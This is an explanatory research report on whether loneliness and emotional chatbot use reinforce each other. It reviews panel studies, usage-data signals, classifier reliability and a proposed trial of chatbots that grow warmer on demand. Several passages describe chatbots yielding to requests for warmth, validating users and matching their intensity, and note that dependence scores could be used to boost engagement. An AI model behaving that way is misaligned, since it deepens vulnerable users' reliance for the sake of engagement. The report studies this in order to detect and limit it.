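The largest test among adults is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which surveyed 2,149 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) explains that each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. These purposes included advice on life decisions as well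 as companionship and regular social conversation. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of people had used chatbots in these ways. Fewer than half of the participants (979) completed all four surveys.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a significant fall in connection.

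In an interview for 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk described the effects of use on isolation and of isolation on use as small and similar in size. An increase in loneliness has to pass through both effects to feed back on itself, so two small effects make a very weak loop. In the equations above, the loop gain is bd/((1 − a)(1 − c)). If, for illustration, 0.6 of both use and loneliness carried over between waves and both cross-lags were 0.1, the gain would be about 0.06. With the same carryover and equal cross-lags, each cross-lag would have to be 0.4 for the gain to reach one.

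That calculation describes the average person, and the effects could be much larger for a few people. But the average frequency of social use did not change significantly over the year, which is further evidence that runaway growth is uncommon.

Folk advised against calling the result a "spiral", because something else in people's lives might make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots, but he did consider it "suggestive of a negative feedback loop". He evidently meant a loop with bad effects, which an engineer would call positive feedback. Participants also reported major life events, such as moving, breaking up or becoming a parent, and these did not predict greater chatbot use. Such events are therefore unlikely to explain the link, although a list of events would miss depression that develops gradually.

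### Why two measures of loneliness disagree

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that emotional isolation is easier to change than a sense of social connection. Dunn would not expect a few months of chatbot use to reshape a person's whole self-image. If Dunn is right, both results are correct, and the chatbot affects how people feel before it affects how they see their place among others.

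Measurement noise would explain this result equally well. Answers to a single question tend to be noisier than scores on a longer questionnaire. A noisier measure accounts less well for how isolated people already were, so chatbot use can act as a clue to that earlier isolation, as it did with Anna and Ben. The link from use to loneliness appeared only with the single-question measure, which was more likely to produce a false link.

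The evidence that lonelier people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier. The first result holds on both measures, while the second depends on one survey question. A claim that the relationship runs both ways can be no stronger than the second result. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues and the French trial give some independent support to the second direction, since people became less lonely without AI and lonelier with more of it. Neither trial tested whether the change in loneliness then affected how much people wanted to use AI.

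### Adolescents

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the long-term evidence on teenagers as especially limited. In the main panel study, a Chinese team led by Huang surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

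*Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* contrasts this with research on internet addiction, which has found effects in both directions. It also reports that two motives, escaping problems and seeking company, partly explained the link from distress to dependence. This looks more like the coping that teenagers described on the Character.AI forum than like a feedback loop.

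With only two waves, Huang's team could not compare each teenager with their own average, so the link from distress to dependence may partly reflect stable differences between teenagers. Such differences less easily explain why no link appeared from dependence to distress, because they tend to create false links in both directions. Dependence may still have harmed some teenagers while benefiting others, or caused other kinds of harm, such as lost friendships. The team also adapted its measure of dependence from scales for other technology addictions, and a pupil who cannot stop using AI for homework might score highly without ever seeking affection from it.

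### Newer panels of companion users and students

Two panel studies published in September 2026 examined emotional use more closely. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app more intensively at the start used it more for companionship at the end (coefficient 0.32), and those who started with companionship as their main purpose later used it more intensively (0.40). Sharing personal information at the start predicted neither outcome. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the different aspects of engagement reinforce one another.

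With only two waves, however, a lasting desire for company could produce both links. The comparison is also between two kinds of demand, so in the two-equation model of supply and demand it is relevant to r, the share of demand that carries over, but not to how the chatbot responded.

Among the 331 people who still used chatbots a year later, the number who described their relationship with the characters in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This is some of the best evidence that what people seek from a chatbot can change over a year. But these users also described more kinds of use in general, and the figures leave out the 108 people who had stopped.

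The evidence on well-being is weaker. Heavier engagement at the start had no clear direct link with well-being a year later. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and those who were heavily engaged at the end had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a path from sustained use to lower well-being. But they measured later engagement, well-being and time with others in the same survey, so unhappiness and a lack of company may instead have led people to use chatbots more.

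The 63% dropout rate makes a strong feedback loop harder to detect, because intensive users, the people most likely to be caught in one, were less likely to return for the second survey. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for dropout, but it can only adjust for differences that the first survey captured or that the correction's assumptions cover.

The other panel study found partial evidence of a benefit. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students rated statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for." Those who felt more supported at the second survey were less lonely at the third (coefficient −0.17). A typical difference in support went with a difference of about 0.9 points on a loneliness scale from 8 to 32. The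 same link between the first and second surveys was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Over both intervals, though, students who felt more supported by AI became more anxious about dealing with people (0.16 each time), and anxious students went on to be lonelier. Feeling supported by AI may ease loneliness while making students more anxious around other people. Or shy students may find AI especially supportive and grow more anxious for other reasons. Hu tried a model that compares students with their own averages, but it did not produce a stable solution, so we can't tell from the published results which explanation is right. Hu also recruited whole classes without recording which class each student was in, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

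The apparent relief from loneliness occurred among students with strong support from family and friends. Those with little such support got no clear benefit but did not become lonelier. If this holds up, chatbots may do the least to reduce the need for comfort among the people who need it most.

| Panel | Did lonelier or more distressed people later use AI more? | Did heavier users later feel worse? |
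|---|---|---|
| 2,149 adults, question on isolation | Yes | Yes |
| 2,149 adults, measure of connection | Yes | No |
| 3,843 adolescents | Yes, with greater dependence | No |
| 439 Character.AI users | Not tested | No direct link |
| 1,200 students (feeling supported by AI) | Not among the main results | Less lonely over one interval, more anxious over both |

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a smaller panel study that also found a benefit. Among 291 older people living alone, frequent users of an AI smart speaker became less lonely over two months. Depression fell among both frequent and occasional users, so something other than the amount of use may have helped.

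### Surveys that ask only once

Few studies of AI dependence follow the same people over time. Diel and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on the subject. Nineteen were cross-sectional correlational studies, which measure everything at a single time, and only one was a longitudinal correlational study. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and also found that most were cross-sectional.

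In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, by 1.2 points on a three-question scale, but among the users, the more dependent were lonelier. AI companionship may relieve loneliness until people come to depend on it. It could also be that sociable older people are quicker to try a chatbot, and that the loneliest of those who try it come to depend on it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and Chen and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time.

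The gap between users and non-users was widest among people with few friends and relatives to turn to, whereas the students in Hu's study benefited only if they had plenty of support. The results may differ because of the participants' ages and countries or the wording of the questions, or because Chen and colleagues did not know how lonely people had been before using AI.

Combining many one-time surveys makes a correlation more precise but doesn't show its direction. Diel and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Dong and colleagues that pooled 21 papers and found positive effects in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness. This may not be evidence of a loop, because the field has few panel studies and most of the underlying data probably comes from one-time surveys. In those, the correlation between use and loneliness is the same whichever one a researcher treats as the cause.

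Another meta-analysis, *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2025), pooled four cross-sectional studies with 3,325 participants and found no clear link between chatbot use and social connectedness. The estimate was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.75 to 0.55, so the link could be strong in either direction. Almost all of the variation in results came from differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group of users. Wei and colleagues also pooled four experiments and found a large benefit, but these had only 174 participants in total and the result depended heavily on individual studies.

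### What the surveys leave out

Even a flawless panel with strong effects in both directions would not establish the loop between demand and supply. Suppose talking to a chatbot makes Ines lonelier, and loneliness makes her talk to it more. This could happen even if the chatbot gave everyone the same mild sympathy and never adjusted to her. In the two-equation model, her use would raise d0, the need that comes from the rest of her life, while m, the chatbot's response to her demand, stayed at zero.

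None of these panels recorded what people asked for or what the chatbot replied. Hu came closest by asking students how supported they felt, but Shi and colleagues found in experiments that people can perceive different amounts of empathy in equally empathetic replies. Hours and frequency are also crude measures of demand. In a separate experiment that Dunn describes, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. If Ines spent an hour working out how to apologise to her sister, and another user spent an hour hearing that his sister was to blame, a survey of social chatbot use would record one hour for each.

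## Signals of a loop in usage data

A company that runs a chatbot can look for a loop in its records of what each user wrote, what the model replied and when the user came back. It needs separate scores for how much emotional intensity the user seeks and how much the model supplies, and enough sessions from the same person to see whether changes in each score follow changes in the other.

### What to measure

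In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for 14 signs of emotional overreliance in 114 chat histories donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. The signs included letting the AI decide whether a reaction was justified and telling it that nobody else could meet the user's needs. At least one sign appeared in 72 of the histories, but only 9.8% of users' messages contained any, and five histories accounted for 61% of those messages. In 12 histories, the team found harm linked to the relationship with the AI, such as distress or a loss of autonomy. At least 60 of the 72 histories with a sign showed no such harm, so a company that reacted to every affectionate message would mostly react to harmless ones.

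People seldom write that they have come back against their own wishes. The sign of compulsive return appeared once in 12,726 messages, although the times of users' visits might have revealed more. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that frequency of use and change in use over time may indicate dependence better than session length. Participants who felt dependent tended to say their use had "increased a lot", while the others tended to say "increased a little", so an increase alone does not separate the two groups well.

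A company can also count how often the model's replies direct users towards other people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to do this when someone prefers talking to AI. It also says that OpenAI will make tests for emotional reliance standard before new releases.

The table marks a signal as supported if researchers have linked it to dependence, a preference for AI, or a supply response. None of these signals proves a loop by itself.

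| Side | Signal | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A rising share of messages seeking reassurance or affection | Partly supported | Phang and colleagues found more such messages among users who saw ChatGPT as a friend, but a rising share in only a few heavy users |
| User | Requests to make a reply warmer | Proposal | Models comply, but such requests may not grow |
| User | Regenerating a reply until it is warmer | Proposal | None yet |
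| User | Faster return after distress | Proposal | Frequency of use has some support as a sign of dependence |
| User | Failed attempts to stop | Supported by self-reports | 45 of the 197 Reddit entries that reported symptoms of addiction described relapse |
| User | Fewer mentions of other people | Proposal | Nguyen and colleagues found only five messages dismissing the need to talk to others |
| Model | Rate of validation and affection | Supported | Validation was among the behaviours that predicted a later preference for AI in the study by Shi and colleagues |
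| Model | Replies more intense than the message answered | Partly supported | Chatbots averaged more joy and sadness than users in shared screenshots |
| Model | Yielding when pressed for warmth | Supported in tests | Models shifted by about four points out of ten on request |
| Model | Pointing to other people | Proposal | OpenAI trains for it, but its effect on demand is unknown |
| Joint | Each side's change predicts the other's next change | Partly supported | Mehta and colleagues found two-way influence for delusions, not affection |
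| Joint | The link strengthens over weeks | Proposal | None yet |

Users sometimes regenerate a reply because it is wrong or too long, so a company looking for signs of a loop should count only the cases in which the reply a user kept was warmer than the ones they rejected. It should record the number of emotional messages as well as their share of all messages, because the share can stay flat while the number grows.

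Model signals need a fixed point of comparison. If the replies to Ines grow warmer, the cause may be her requests or a new version of the model. Running the same test conversations on every version would help separate the two. OpenAI has begun simulating extended conversations about mental health for its tests, and a company could do the same for requests for affection.

Falling use does not always mean recovery. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion distant, the user felt rejected and grieved, and then stopped using it. The company's usage data would have shown only a drop to zero.

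### A worked example with ten sessions

Suppose a researcher gives each of ten of Ines's sessions a demand score and a supply score from 0 to 10. The demand score covers only what she writes before the model's first reply, so the model's replies in that session can't have influenced it. The supply score covers those replies. The numbers are invented.

| Session | Demand | Change in demand | Supply | Change in supply |
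|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 3 | |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | +2 | 5 | +1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 6 | +1 |
| 7 | 6 | +1 | 8 | +2 |
| 8 | 5 | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 7 | −1 |
| 10 | 7 | +2 | 8 | +1 |

At first sight, Ines's sessions seem to show a loop. The correlation between her demand and the supply that follows it in the same session is 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between supply and her demand in the next session is 0.70.

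But any two scores that climb over the same weeks will be correlated. To see how much of the 0.70 comes from the shared climb, the researcher can keep the demand scores as they are, shuffle the nine changes in supply, and rebuild the supply scores from them. Supply still goes from 3 to 8, but its rises now come at arbitrary times. Two such shuffles give correlations of 0.71 and 0.73, so the original 0.70 is no evidence that Ines responds to the replies.

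Comparing changes instead of levels removes most of the shared trend:

- **Supply response.** In the five sessions where demand rose, supply rose by 1.2 points on average. In the other four, it fell by 0.25.
- **Demand response.** After the four sessions where supply rose and another session followed, demand rose by 0.5 points on average. After the four where supply did not rise, demand rose by 0.75.

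Shuffling also shows how easily chance could produce these gaps. There are 126 ways to choose which five of the nine changes in supply go with a rise in demand, and only the actual choice gives a gap as large as the first gap. For the demand response, 50 of the 70 possible arrangements favour a loop at least as much as the real order does. The model clearly responds to changes in Ines's demand, but there is no sign that her demand responds to changes in what the model supplies.

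Ten sessions are too few to rule out a demand response, and the method is slightly biased against finding one. An unusually needy day is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Because supply rises on the needy day, demand will tend to fall after a rise in supply even if the replies have no effect. Including Ines's current demand in the model can correct for this, but not for an outside cause such as her father's illness.

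With hundreds of sessions, the researcher could compare the early weeks with the late ones to see whether the link strengthens. A stronger link would suggest either that Ines is becoming more sensitive to affection or that the model is learning what she likes. A loop can exist without this change, since demand can grow even if Ines and the model keep responding to each other in the same way.

### How a classifier scores a message

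Nobody can read millions of messages, so companies use language models to score them. Phang and colleagues published the prompts for OpenAI's set of 25 classifiers, which work in two stages:

1. Five broad classifiers check whether a conversation shows signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence.
2. If one of them finds something, narrower classifiers look for particular cues. Twelve examine the user's messages, six examine the model's, and two examine a message together with its reply.

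Each narrow classifier is a question to a language model. One example is "Did the assistant's last message use a pet name such as 'honey'?" The model also receives the preceding messages for context, and answers yes, no or unsure.

The version that works message by message marks a whole conversation if it classifies any one message as positive, which creates false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly marks 1% of messages, it will mark about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Ines might then appear to grow more emotional when her conversations had only become longer. Phang and colleagues adjust for length in a separate analysis, and a study of loops could avoid the problem by using rates per message.

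Scoring users' messages separately from the model's replies helps show which side the emotion comes from. In the 28-day trial that accompanied OpenAI's study, ChatGPT's engaging voice produced more emotional cues than its neutral voice, but users' messages did not show the same pattern. A researcher who scored only whole conversations could have mistaken the model's added warmth for greater user demand for emotion.

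OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and compared the scores with survey answers from about 400 users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend sought support and expressed affection more often. This is reasonable evidence that the scores can distinguish groups of users, but Phang and colleagues do not regard them as precise descriptions of single conversations.

### How well classifiers agree with people, and with themselves

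People also disagree about what counts as affection or validation. Nguyen and colleagues had three to five people code each chat history. Their median chance-corrected agreement was 0.73 for the signs of overreliance, but only 0.53 for compulsive return. In *MATE* (2025), two people marked features of 200 model replies. They agreed well on whether a reply was formal (0.87) but much less on whether it contained a marker of agreement with the user (0.40).

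*Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports a similar problem with emotions. When new annotators relabelled lines from four standard dialogue collections, they agreed less on rare emotions than on neutral and common ones. OpenAI reports that even clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable.

Language models can come close to human coders on many of these judgements. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open models and found at least one satisfactory set-up for 12 of the 14 signs. They chose the best of many set-ups using the same data they tested them on, so the results probably overstate how well the detectors work. Every set-up missed all the examples of the other two signs, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others. Both matter for a loop, but the data contained only six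 examples of the two combined, too few to show much about how well a detector could do.

A classifier can also score the same text differently each time it runs. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models score 552 segments of Polish call-centre conversations four times each, using 213 measures of the speaker's state and the interaction. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from real differences between segments and how much from noise between runs. Only 31 measures were highly reliable on all three models when scored from a single run, and averaging the four runs raised that number to 89. Measures of emotion had an average reliability of only about 0.5 on the two Gemini models, while simple counts were stable.

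Call-centre audio is very different from conversations with an AI model, but the results suggest two precautions for anyone looking for a loop. A company should average scores over several runs or many messages before drawing conclusions about a user. It should also use the same classifier throughout a study, because switching could make everyone's demand for emotional intensity appear to jump. Even among the 89 measures that were stable after averaging, only 19 gave nearly the same values on all three models.

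### Why most flags would be wrong

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of messages showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues collected data that December, but they counted conversations with Claude rather than users. They found severe attachment in between one in 10,000 and one in 300 conversations.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of affected users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the rest (its specificity). If 0.15% of users are affected, the results for 100,000 users would be:

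| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flags (about 12%) are correct. The detector would wrongly flag about 8 million of 800 million weekly users. If one conversation in 10,000 were affected, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the 0.15% figure, which also comes from automated detection. A detector that missed every affected user and wrongly flagged 0.15% of the others would give almost the same figure. OpenAI acknowledges that finding a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false positives, and that its estimates may change materially.

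A detector can do well in tests and still produce mostly false alarms when the messages it looks for are rare. Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs on sets with one positive message for every four negative ones, and warn that precision would differ at natural rates. A detector that finds 90% of the positives in such a set, and is right in 90% of its flags, wrongly flags 2.5% of the negatives. Claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs appeared 16 times in the 12,726 messages, so the same detector would correctly flag about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 318 other messages. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because half of the negatives in the test were deliberately difficult.

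A company can raise the share of flags that are correct by looking where the problem is more common. If 5% of a group of heavy users were affected, 83% of flags in that group would be correct. Requiring a flag in two separate weeks would raise that share for all users from 12% to 92%, but only if the errors in the two weeks were independent. The errors would not be independent, because a novelist who writes love scenes with a chatbot will set off the detector every week.

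Even a correct flag would show only that a user is attached, which can also result from loneliness or a stable taste for warmth. The share of flagged users in a reinforcing loop would therefore be smaller than the share who are attached.

### Grief, fiction and therapy homework

A man whose wife has just died might write to a chatbot every night, ask for comfort more often than before and mention fewer people, which are three of the proposed user signals. If he is grieving rather than becoming dependent, his demand should fall over the following months even if the model stays just as warm, so a company could tell the two apart by waiting. But waiting could harm him if he is becoming dependent.

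Fiction is harder to deal with because it may fill a user's entire chat history. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of their original 155 chat histories by hand because they consisted entirely of roleplay. A company would have to do this automatically, and fiction is often hard to separate from real feeling because people can express real longing through a character.

Therapy homework can produce the same signals as a loop. A therapist might ask a client to write down a self-critical thought each evening and test it against the evidence. If the client does this with a chatbot, the log will record daily visits, self-doubt and requests for reassurance, even though the exercise is meant to reduce the need for reassurance. Asking the user would often resolve the ambiguity faster than building a better classifier.

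### Privacy and the use of several apps

To detect a loop, a company has to link one person's conversations over months, which is intrusive. In OpenAI's study of heavy users, classifiers labeled the conversations without anyone reading them, and the researchers kept only the labels, tied to an internal identifier. This protects the text, but a list of users who seem lonely or dependent is itself sensitive. Without access to the text, nobody could check a surprising label against the conversation that produced it.

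OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance. Extending them to reliance would be harder to justify, because the danger is less immediate and most flags would be wrong.

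A company could also use the same data to strengthen a loop, since scores that identify users who respond to affection could help it increase return visits. In their essay on emotional dependence, Shi and colleagues argue that regulators should require companies to keep emotional support separate from measures of engagement such as time spent and message volume. It would be safer to show the trend in the scores only to the user, who knows whether a death in the family or work on a novel might explain it.

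One company's logs also cover only part of a person's use. If Ines moved her evening conversations from ChatGPT to Replika, OpenAI would see her demand fall and Replika would see a new user who was intense from the first day. Neither company could tell that her total demand had not changed. Users can donate their histories from several apps, and a phone can record when each app is open without storing any text. But donors choose to take part, and many exports are incomplete. In the collection that Nguyen and colleagues started from, only 63 of the 130 people had usable timestamps, which are needed to measure how soon a user returns.

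### Whether reminders help

Some US states require certain companion apps to remind users that they are not talking to a real person. This makes some sense, because someone who believes a chatbot misses them may feel obliged to return.

WXPR's *More people turning to AI instead of human counselors* reports that researchers in Michigan and Wisconsin disagree and see little evidence that such reminders work. One of them, Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University, warns that vulnerable people may see a chatbot as their only safe outlet, and that repeatedly reminding them it isn't real could make them feel worse.

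Many attached users already know that their companion is not human, including the user who grieved for one after an update and the teenager who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school. Reminding them of this tells them nothing new and may feel like a rejection. In a loop, that rejection could even raise demand for a while, if the user then asks the model for reassurance and gets it.

False alarms make the choice of message more important. With the detector described above, about seven people would get a reminder by mistake for every one who was affected. A widower might find it cruel to be told mid-conversation that nobody is there, but asking who else he has been able to talk to would do little harm even if the flag was wrong. OpenAI trains its models to take this second approach, encouraging contact with other people without withdrawing support.

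Shi and colleagues propose that companies tell every new user that conversations may come to involve emotional support and may change whom they want to turn to later. This avoids singling anyone out and needs no detector, but people may forget a notice they read months before it became relevant. A company could test which approach works by randomly varying the message that flagged users receive and measuring both their later demand and how they feel.

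## A study that could confirm or rule out a loop

To find out whether a loop exists, researchers would have to vary how strongly a chatbot responds to its user's demand for emotional intensity. The long trials of warmth and affirmation kept the chatbot's behavior fixed, and the trials that changed how much people talked to AI mostly used ordinary chatbots. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned some people a chatbot that responds more strongly to this demand than the one others received.

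The closest study is a planned trial of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, among middle-aged and older adults with chronic pain. Its protocol, *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, includes a four-week comparison of Wysa with and without features that offer help when preset criteria are met. The comparison will vary how Wysa adapts to its users, but not how affectionate it becomes in response to their requests.

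The following design is a proposal. It combines methods that researchers have published separately, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole.

### Three versions of one chatbot

For twelve weeks, participants would use a chatbot as often or as little as they liked. Researchers would randomly assign each person one of three versions:

- The responsive chatbot becomes warmer when its user seeks more affection or reassurance, and cooler when the user seeks less.
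- The matched chatbot is as warm each week as the average responsive chatbot, whatever its own user asks for.
- The steady chatbot stays moderately warm throughout. It answers a request for more intensity kindly, without becoming more intense.

If Ines asked to be treated like a close friend, only the responsive chatbot would start using endearments because she had asked.

Comparing the matched and steady groups shows the effect of extra warmth. Comparing the responsive and matched groups shows whether warmth has a different effect when it follows demand. If there is a loop, demand should grow fastest in the responsive group, even though the matched chatbots are equally warm on average. This is because the responsive chatbot gives the most warmth to the people most affected by it, and its users can learn that asking for warmth gets them more of it.

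The difference in average demand could still be small. In the two-equation model, users with demand responses (k) of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 settle at demand levels of 5.6, 10 and 27.5 with a responsive chatbot (m = 0.6), an average of 14.4. A matched chatbot would supply each of them with 9.6 units a week, and their demand would settle at 10.9, 13.3 and 15.7, an average of 13.3. The most susceptible user's demand is nevertheless far higher with the responsive chatbot. If all three users had the same k, the averages would be identical. Researchers should therefore compare how widely demand varies within each group, as well as its average.

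To match the warmth of the two groups' chatbots, researchers could start the matched group a week after the responsive one. Each week they would score the responsive chatbots' replies for warmth, average the scores for each user and then across users, and set every matched chatbot to that level for the same week of its own trial. Averaging by user first keeps a few heavy users from dominating the result. The researchers should let the number of messages differ between groups, because wanting to talk more is part of demand.

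Kirk and colleagues' steering vector would suit this task. In their tests, one step in intended warmth changed Llama's score by 2.39 points with the vector, while equivalent written instructions changed Claude's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78. However, they tested the vector's resistance to users' requests at extreme settings, and it may be weaker at moderate ones. A second model should score the replies as the trial runs so the researchers can correct any drift.

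### Random changes from week to week

Researchers can learn more from each participant by adding a micro-randomised trial, in which they randomise each person's treatment repeatedly. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes HeartSteps, a trial of an app that encourages people to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app had a 60% chance of sending an activity suggestion, and a wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

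In the chatbot trial, the researchers could randomly make each person's chatbot slightly warmer or cooler than their group's level every week. Ines's father might still fall ill, but his illness would be as likely to begin in a cooler week as in a warmer one. The researchers could then estimate k from the difference in demand after warmer and cooler weeks.

These small changes are also the most direct test of a loop, because extra demand should last longer when the chatbot responds to it. The table shows the effect of adding one unit of warmth for one week, using the illustrative values from the two-equation model (r = 0.6, k = 0.5, and m = 0.6 for the responsive chatbot).

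| Weeks after the warmer week | Extra demand, matched or steady chatbot | Extra demand, responsive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

This difference should appear even if the average demand in the groups is the same.

The researchers could instead randomise every conversation. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) used a similar design in a psychotherapy class, randomly assigning one of four follow-up activities whenever a student completed a practice session. Because students decided when to practise, some were randomised more often than others. A chatbot trial with this design would give the most weight to the people who visit most often. A companion whose manner changed at every visit might also seem erratic.

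*MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, explains that micro-randomisation is best suited to short-term effects. An effect may also be offset later. Qian and colleagues note that someone who walks after receiving a suggestion may walk less at other times. Similarly, a warm week might bring Ines's next visit forward without adding any visits overall. The study needs the three long-term groups to show whether short-term effects add up. BariFit, a 120-day trial for people who had had weight-loss surgery, has already combined the two methods. It assigned each person one rule for adjusting their step goals and randomised other messages daily.

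The effect of warmth may also change during the trial. In *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015), Liao, Klasnja and colleagues expected HeartSteps suggestions to work better as people learned to use them, then less well as people began to ignore them. Comparing early and late weeks would show whether users were becoming more sensitive to warmth or getting used to it.

### Measuring what people want

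The main measure of demand should be a choice people make outside the conversation. Counting how often they ask for affection or reassurance without prompting could understate demand, because someone with a steady chatbot may stop asking when it doesn't work, while wanting affection as much as ever. Every four weeks, all participants could briefly try the same three unlabelled styles and choose one, as in the final study by Ibrahim and colleagues. One of the options should be an ordinary chatbot.

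The number of visits is another measure of demand, provided that the researchers pay people for completing surveys and not for talking. Guingrich and Graziano paid weekly bonuses of $5 to $10 for using Replika or playing word games on at least five days. The bonuses kept people to the schedule, but they also made use during the trial weak evidence of demand.

Their follow-up four weeks later is more informative. Only 14 of the 65 people from the Replika group who responded (22%) had continued after the trial, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) from the word-game group. Three weeks with a companion app evidently did not leave most people wanting to continue. However, the word games were a demanding comparison, and people who seek out a companion may react differently from people assigned one. In the proposed trial, everyone could keep a steady chatbot for three months afterwards, so differences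 in use would reflect what people had come to want rather than which chatbot they still had.

Kirk and colleagues' weekly question about sadness would measure separation distress. To avoid the jump they saw in the final week, researchers could also schedule a two-day break in the middle of the trial and ask about it afterwards.

The study would need to measure time with other people and the wish for company separately, because a chatbot could increase demand by changing a user's life outside the app. After one week in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people using Replika reported a stronger wish for company and support than people playing word games (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). They did so again after two weeks, but not after three.

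### How long and how many people

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that a study needs at least four weeks to reveal nonlinear changes. A loop could take longer to detect, because in the two-equation model with a gain of 0.75, demand completes about a third of its rise in four weeks and 72% in twelve. Surveys one and three months after the trial would show whether any difference lasts.

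For a rough sample size, the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues found effects of about 0.2, and detecting an effect that size would take 392 people per group. Comparing all three groups requires a stricter threshold, which raises this to about 520. If a quarter drop out, the trial would have to recruit about 2,100 people in total, roughly as many as Kirk and colleagues did.

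The difference between the responsive and matched groups could easily be half as large, which would require four times as many people, or about 8,400. If the loop affects only a minority, researchers could find it more easily by counting the people whose demand rises steeply. With about 580 people per group completing the trial, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of such people from 5% to 10%.

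People who stop using the chatbot should stay in the analysis with their use recorded as zero, as in the main analysis by Zhang and colleagues.

### From two responses to a loop gain

In the trial, the researchers set the responsive chatbot's supply response, m, themselves. To apply the results to ChatGPT or Replika, they would have to measure m in those products. They could write one problem in five versions, from calm to desperate, send each version many times, and calculate how much warmer the replies become with each step in neediness. None of the versions should ask for warmth, because the chatbot might then reply warmly to follow the instruction rather than in response to the need.

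People can play this role instead of software. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), participants talked to GPT-4o and were randomly assigned to react to its first answer with anger, blame or praise. Using people would guard against the excessive politeness of simulated users.

The scripted users should also have a conversation history. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models and found that giving them information about the user generally increased emotional validation. According to Penn State, another study used two weeks of real everyday conversations from 38 people. MIT News reports that personalisation features often made the models more agreeable. A test that begins with an empty history could therefore underestimate m for someone like Ines, who has confided in her chatbot for weeks.

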